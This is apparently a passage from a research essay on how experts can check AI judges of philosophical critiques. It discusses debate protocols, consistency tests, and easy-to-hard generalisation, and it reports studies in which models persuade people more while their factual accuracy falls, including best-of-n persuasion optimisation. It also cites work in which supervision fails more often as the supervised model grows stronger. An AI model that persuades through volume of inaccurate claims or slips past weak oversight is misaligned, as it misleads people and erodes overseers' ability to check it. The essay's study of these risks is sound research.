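where *d* is the number of levels and ρ measures how easily errors in the supporting claims overturn the conclusion. For the claim with 66 papers, ρ is 4. With three such levels, Bob succeeds at least once in 64 attempts, so about 190 repetitions would expose Alice with 95% probability. Checking everything would mean examining 99³, or about 970,000, claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can need substantially fewer steps if all it can do with human judges is ask them for verdicts.

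If an argument needs all of its premises, ρ is the number of premises, so a twenty-step deduction has a ρ of 20 even when it is sound. Li and colleagues defend the restriction by saying that people should distrust fragile arguments that depend on fuzzy judgements at each step. This seems right for most philosophy, because if each of twenty premises independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%. But the restriction also excludes long arguments that are sound.

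The mathematics also relies on people judging the smallest claims correctly. Even after discussion, LMCA's raters still disagreed about the critique that compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removes their legs. A debate that narrowed the dispute to this comparison would clarify what they disagree about, but the verdict would still depend on which rater judged it.

### Persuasion without accuracy

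Recent experiments suggest that people do not reliably find accurate arguments more convincing than inaccurate ones, so persuasive critiques may not be good ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of the conversations, participants rated their agreement with a political or charity-related stance from 0 to 100 before and after. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. The models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a fundraising experiment, a model's effect on donations was more than three times that of professional canvassers.

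The advantage seems to come from quantity. The models averaged 294 words per message, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. People could hardly tell when claims were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

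The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again a median of ten months later.

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts up to 27%, but where these methods increased persuasion, they also reduced factual accuracy. One method was a form of best-of-n selection, in which the model wrote at least 12 replies and a reward model picked the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. Training a generator on human approval carries the same danger of making its arguments more persuasive but less accurate.

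These studies don't show that experts would misrank critiques. The participants were members of the public who heard only one side and rated how far they agreed with a stance, not how good the arguments were. LMCA's raters, by contrast, work slowly and give little credit for rhetoric.

The findings suggest that an expert who can check three claims may fall back on her overall impression when a critique makes 37 on a subject she doesn't know. The near-zero correlation suggests that feeling misled is a poor guide, at least for the public. One precaution is to limit each critique to one objection and a maximum length, as Kenton and colleagues did with their critics. Researchers could test this more directly by giving experts the same objection twice, once alone and once surrounded by extra claims, some of them false. If experts rated the padded version higher, they would have the same weakness.

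### Tests on questions with known answers

If an expert can't check a judge's verdicts directly, she can test the judge on questions with known answers. The studies on code, logic and mathematics all do this, and planting errors in arguments makes it possible there too. Such tests can reveal a bad judge, such as a model that overlooks an obvious gap in a short argument and so shouldn't be used to rank long ones.

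When a judge is tested on questions with known answers, passing is weaker evidence than failing about how well it assesses philosophical arguments. Questions have known answers because somebody found a reliable way to settle them, and philosophical questions stay open largely because nobody has. A judge may pass by using methods that don't exist for philosophical questions, or by remembering the answers from training.

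On the Conceptual Reasoning Index, Claude Fable 5 got 98% of DTBench's decision-theory questions right, according to Cooper and colleagues, but the highest scores on LMCA are still well below its estimated ceiling. A model that answers questions with clear solutions almost perfectly may therefore not judge arguments as well, even when the subjects overlap.

### Logical consistency

Another check needs no known answers. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that some moral claims are objectively true and, when asked separately, a 40% chance that some moral claims are objectively true and people can come to know them. The second claim implies the first, so it can't be more probable. At least one of the answers is wrong, and anyone can see this without having a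 view on moral truth.

Models wrote almost 14,000 such tests for ACCoRD, of 18 types, some about probabilities and others about preferences. Cooper and colleagues checked and approved 567, and only those count towards the index. They regard a model's inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that people shouldn't, by default, trust its reasoning about those questions.

The same idea applies to a judge of critiques. If a judge gives Critique 1 an overall rating of 0.9 but also says the rebuttal refutes it completely, one of the two verdicts has to change. An expert who can't assess the critique or the rebuttal can still see the conflict.

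But consistent answers can all be wrong. A model that gives every statement a probability of 50% would never fail the test about moral claims. A judge who thinks only religious arguments have value could also rank every critique consistently. On questions with known answers, researchers can measure how often consistent judges are right. Where no answer is known, consistency rules out some combinations of verdicts but usually leaves many views that contradict each other.

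### From easy cases to hard ones

Researchers could also train or test a judge on critiques that experts can assess, then rely on it for harder ones. They would hope that a judge that can recognise a gap in a five-step argument will also recognise one in a fifty-step argument.

A judge trained on easy arguments may fail on hard ones because hard arguments can go wrong in different ways. In a short critique, the mistake is usually in a single sentence. In a long one, a word's meaning may shift so gradually over twenty pages that each paragraph is acceptable on its own. A judge trained on short critiques has never needed to check for this. It may also have learned a shortcut that works on easy cases but fails on hard ones, such as checking whether the critique quotes the position correctly.

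In mathematics or programming, researchers can hide the answers to hard problems and see how far a judge's accuracy falls. With conceptual arguments, they can do this only when the best experts can assess the arguments themselves. One possible test would recruit students with no background in philosophy and have them rate LMCA's critiques, half with a model's rebuttals and half without. Comparing the students' ratings with the experts' would show whether the rebuttals helped and whether they helped less with harder critiques.

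If rebuttals brought the students' ratings close to the experts', that would be good evidence that rebuttals can make up for a lack of training, but weaker evidence that they can help experts assess arguments that they cannot assess unaided. Joshua Engels and colleagues, whose 2025 work Elasky and colleagues summarise, tested supervision in four games, including debate, and in all four it succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger. An expert who relies on rebuttals to judge arguments beyond her ability may be in the same position, but she would have no answer key to show how often she was wrong.
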